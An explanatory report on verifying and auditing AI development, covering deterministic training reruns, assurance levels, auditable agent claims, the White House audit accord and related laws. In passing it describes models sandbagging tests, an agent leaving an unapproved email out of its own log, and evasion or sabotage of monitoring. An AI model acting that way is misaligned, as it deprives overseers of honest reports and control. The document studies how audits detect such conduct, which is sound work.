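An honest rerun of training may not reproduce the original weights exactly, because computers round as they add, and the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums into parts and combine them in different orders, so two chips can get slightly different results from the same data. *Hawkeye* (2026) likewise says that when an auditor repeats a model's computation to check its answers,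 the results may not match bit for bit even if the original computation was correct.

The checker therefore needs a tolerance, and a loose tolerance lets some cheating through. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the developer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps in a sampled segment, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, remove the need for a tolerance. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, using software from their employer, Gensyn, that makes different kinds of chip add and round in the same fixed order. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a single step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. No ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers each check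 some of the steps.

This exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, Open-1B was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores lower on benchmarks.

No leading developer is publicly known to let outsiders check its training in either way. Donaghy and colleagues describe Open-1B as the first fully auditable open-source language model, but a fivefold slowdown is a strong reason for larger companies not to follow. Rerunning samples of the training and allowing for small differences would burden them far less, but they would have to trust a checker with their weights and some of their data.

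### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year and had put their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* that Buckmaster claims this work influenced OpenAI's direction.

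*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes from both accounts. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI first prompted its model only after information about their work had reached the company. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them, and OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and got no answer.

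OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It says it then set its agents to work on all the open ones, and they had the solution on 5 September, after about 88 hours. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that neither its researchers nor its agents accessed the mathematicians' private data. In its initial account, however, OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. On 13 September, Popular AI added that no evidence proved the model had been trained on the mathematicians' private work.

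OpenAI's two statements are compatible with each other, because looking up the drafts and training on data derived from them are different routes by which the drafts could have had an effect. Each possible route would have left its own records:

| Question | Records that bear on it | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff or agents open the sessions? | Access logs for stored sessions; the agents' tool calls | OpenAI |
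| Did the sessions, or data derived from them, enter the training? | Provenance records for the training data; the date of the last addition; the account's data-sharing settings | OpenAI; Buckmaster can see the settings and the original sessions |
| Did people pass on ideas from the rumours? | Instructions to the agents; staff messages from early September | OpenAI |

Outsiders can check whether the published proof is correct, but they can't learn from that where its ideas came from. They would need OpenAI's consent or a court order to see the other records.

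Sampled reruns would probably not help with the training question. Choi and colleagues write that an efficient check is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items, and one user's sessions are a tiny part of a large model's data. Comparing hashes would also fail if OpenAI had removed names from the text, since any edit changes the hash.

Another of Choi and colleagues' tests is more promising. A model usually predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect then fades. A checker with Buckmaster's drafts and OpenAI's intermediate checkpoints could look for a jump in how well the model predicts the drafts. Heavy editing of the drafts could hide that jump, so finding none would be weaker evidence than a complete provenance record.

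If that record showed that nothing from the sessions had entered the training, it would rule out that route. If something had, the checker would still not know whether it mattered. OpenAI would have to retrain the model without that material and see whether the agents still found the proof, and even then, one success or failure might be chance.

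## Outside audits and the evidence they need

The Guide leaves most evaluation to the companies that build and supply AI systems, where the managers of development and provision are the main evaluators (section 4.1). Experts not directly involved in building the system, from the same company or another, can make the evaluation more objective. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives third-party evaluation a complementary role for the same reason. It notes that some businesses in Japan already offer this service and that the practice is still spreading. It expects a system similar to the established third-party audits in accounting to develop for AI.

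J-AISI does not name these businesses in section 4.1, set up an accreditation scheme, or specify which records a company should show an outsider. A company could also seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Version 1.10 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) referred readers to that standard for evaluating company-wide policies. Version 1.20 replaced the reference with one to a Singaporean framework for agents. Certification has limits in any case, because a certifier could confirm that the travel insurer has a procedure for reviewing its chatbot without noticing that the chatbot quotes an expired policy.

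An auditor examines evidence against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. Assurance is the justified confidence that other people can take from that conclusion. An outsider who sends the chatbot test questions and reports a score has done an evaluation, not an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. Verifiability provides the records for this assessment, but an audit also needs a standard and an independent auditor to apply it.

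### How far the comparison with accounting holds

Financial audits depend on four conditions. Accountants agree in advance on what correct accounts look like, the auditor can see the books, the auditor is independent of the client, and an auditor who approves false accounts risks a lawsuit or a ban. As of December 2026, AI audits did not fully meet any of these conditions.

Criteria were the weakest part of auditing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. An accountant can test a revenue figure against published rules, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier AI. Auditors can fall back on laws, technical standards and the company's own safety policy, but a vague policy is easy for the company to comply with.

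In December 2025, most outside evaluators could use an AI system only as an ordinary customer could, according to Brundage and colleagues. The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back.

AI companies choose their evaluators, control their access and sometimes pay them. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Frontier AI may have too few companies for auditors to stay below those limits. If an audit firm worked only for the six companies in the White House accord described below and charged them equally, each would provide 17% of its fees. Many of the people who understand the technology also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from directly holding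 shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

AI auditors also faced few consequences for a wrong opinion. A dissatisfied client could presumably sue for breach of contract, but a member of the public who had relied on the opinion would probably have a harder case. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

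Financial auditing is an imperfect model for AI audits. Auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues connect such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. The public also tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, though auditors promise much less. People could easily misunderstand AI audits in the same way.

### What auditors can learn from outputs and from the inside

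An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. The auditor can prove that the insurer's chatbot gives a wrong answer, but can't prove that it never will, however many correct answers it gives. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations, along with code and documents about its development. With the weights, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently and retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

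Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should test versions of a model without safety filters, to learn what it could do if the filters failed. Auditors should also look for sandbagging, where a model performs badly on purpose during a test. This is hard to detect from outputs, since an incapable model and a sandbagging one may give the same answers.

Yet even an auditor who understands one model thoroughly can draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms:

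- The auditor examines a well-behaved public product and misses a riskier internal one.
- The company changes the instructions, filters, search sources or connected tools after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately cause harm together, for example when an agent chains many harmless steps.
- The company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

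They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its computing power may have trained a model the auditors don't know about.

### Four levels of assurance

Since few audits will go that deep, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit report can tell how much confidence it justifies.

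| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial internal access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
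| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotage of the monitoring; collusion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

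At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check whether managers followed the release procedure, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

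Auditors at these two levels can find mistakes but will probably not find fraud. At AAL-3, they may examine any system or decision, and someone other than the audited company must pay them. AAL-4 is meant for situations where nobody can assume the company is honest, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 soon for the companies nearest the state of the art. They say the evaluation group METR did one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

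The paper acknowledges that these dates and costs are guesses. Its claims about what each level can detect are also expert judgement, since nobody has planted faults in an AI company to see which audits find them. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could benefit from more auditing. The levels are still useful because an auditor who uses them has to state what remains unchecked.

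### Checking one claim against the records

In an earlier paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors proposed ways for AI developers to make claims that others could verify, including third-party audits, audit trails and secure hardware. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes up the narrower question of what an auditor needs in order to check one claim.

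Zhao calls a claim auditable when four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

In the worked example, which uses invented records, a firm's agent sends documents by email, and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment on an authorisation server, which issues permissions, before each email is sent. The agent writes a log, the authorisation server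 records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings do not show which emails the agent sent |
| For one email, all three records agree | This email complied |
| A user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | Claim contradicted |
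| An email has no approval reference, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

One proven exception contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email. Zhao proves that the agent's own log can never provide enough evidence. The agent might send only approved emails in March, or it might send the same emails plus an unapproved one that it leaves out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict in both, and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

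As with the insurer's log, hashing the entries cannot reveal such an omission. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate and that the team running the agent cannot control them. In the example, other departments of the same firm run the server and the gateway. This protects against a careless or dishonest agent team, but an outsider who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from elsewhere, such as the recipients' mail servers. Zhao has not tested the method on a real company and does not cover sampling, which an auditor would almost certainly need when checking millions of emails.

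The method also shows how to improve the Guide's question about whether a system "properly" records data logs. The insurer could claim that every answer its chatbot gave about cover in March drew only on policies in force on the day of the answer. It would name the records for checking this claim: the chatbot's log, the document store's own access log and the underwriters' list of current policies. The mediator could then reject the claim if they found one answer based on the expired policy, or report which missing record prevented a verdict.

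### Secrecy, cost and payment

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to open their records. A stolen copy of a model's weights could be very valuable to a competitor or a hostile state, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. An auditor who works for several AI companies might also carry one company's methods to another.

Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, and different team members can see different parts of the evidence. Before a merger, companies often let a separate "clean team" read documents that the people making commercial decisions may not see. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without seeing it or showing the company the tests. OpenMined, which develops such software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute,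 but only on small systems outside normal service. The reply is therefore convincing for documents and interviews, but less so for full access to a leading model's weights.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, given what they spend on training. It is a much stronger objection for the travel insurer, whose chatbot might cost less than even an AAL-1 audit. The levels were designed for frontier companies, and a smaller business could instead ask an outsider to check one or two claims of the kind Zhao describes.

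The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to solve. A contract can make the fee independent of the result, but the auditor will still want the client's business next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They consider these measures insufficient and want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

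### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, they agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee that reviews compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

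The auditors will arrive before the criteria are ready, possibly by a month or more. In that time they can agree on access, collect evidence, test models and compare a company's conduct with its published safety policy or with existing law. They cannot conclude that the company's controls meet the accord's minimum standards, because those standards will not have been written yet. International assurance standards require a practitioner to ask whether suitable criteria exist before accepting an engagement, so a cautious auditor might sign a contract in December but give no opinion until the accord's standards are ready.

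Starting early could help, because an auditor can warn a company that a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later judge its own work. If each company writes its own standard, a favourable opinion will mean only that the company met a standard it chose, and readers won't be able to compare the six. The White House describes the auditors as hired "to monitor model safety", which adds some doubt about their role. Monitoring is normally management's job, and an auditor that takes it on is less independent when judging how well management does it.

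### Where the law requires an outside check

Legislators have mostly required companies to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but not to hire any. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, but the governor vetoed it. The texts below date from 2025, except for the Paris Call, a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes its terms.

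| Text | Outside check | Who carries it out | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Required of signatories whose models pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | None required; large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators | Anyone the developer chooses | January 2026 |
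| New York's RAISE Act | None required; disclosure rules similar to California's | Anyone the developer chooses | January 2027 |
| Paris Call | Promised "where appropriate" | Outside testers | No deadline |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None required; the government may investigate and give guidance | No outside auditor | In full force since September 2025 |

The EU code is the strongest of these, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories can also skip outside evaluation if their model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The EU's logging duty for high-risk systems is binding. However, Zhao writes that after an amendment in July 2026, it applies only from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

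Japan's law and section 4.1 both let the company decide whether to bring in an outsider. The mediator in the insurance case could ask for the chatbot's logs, but neither text would require the insurer to provide them.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Outside evaluators with deep access can find problems that a company's own checks have missed. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that such evaluators had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

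That same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly over contact with METR. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

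The public statements do not show who is right. But from AAL-2 upwards, auditors rely on interviews with staff, and employees who fear dismissal will tell them less. Brundage and colleagues recommend written access agreements and, at the highest levels, protected channels for whistleblowers. If an agreement also named the employees who may speak to the auditor and the subjects they may discuss, both sides could cite it in a dispute like this one.
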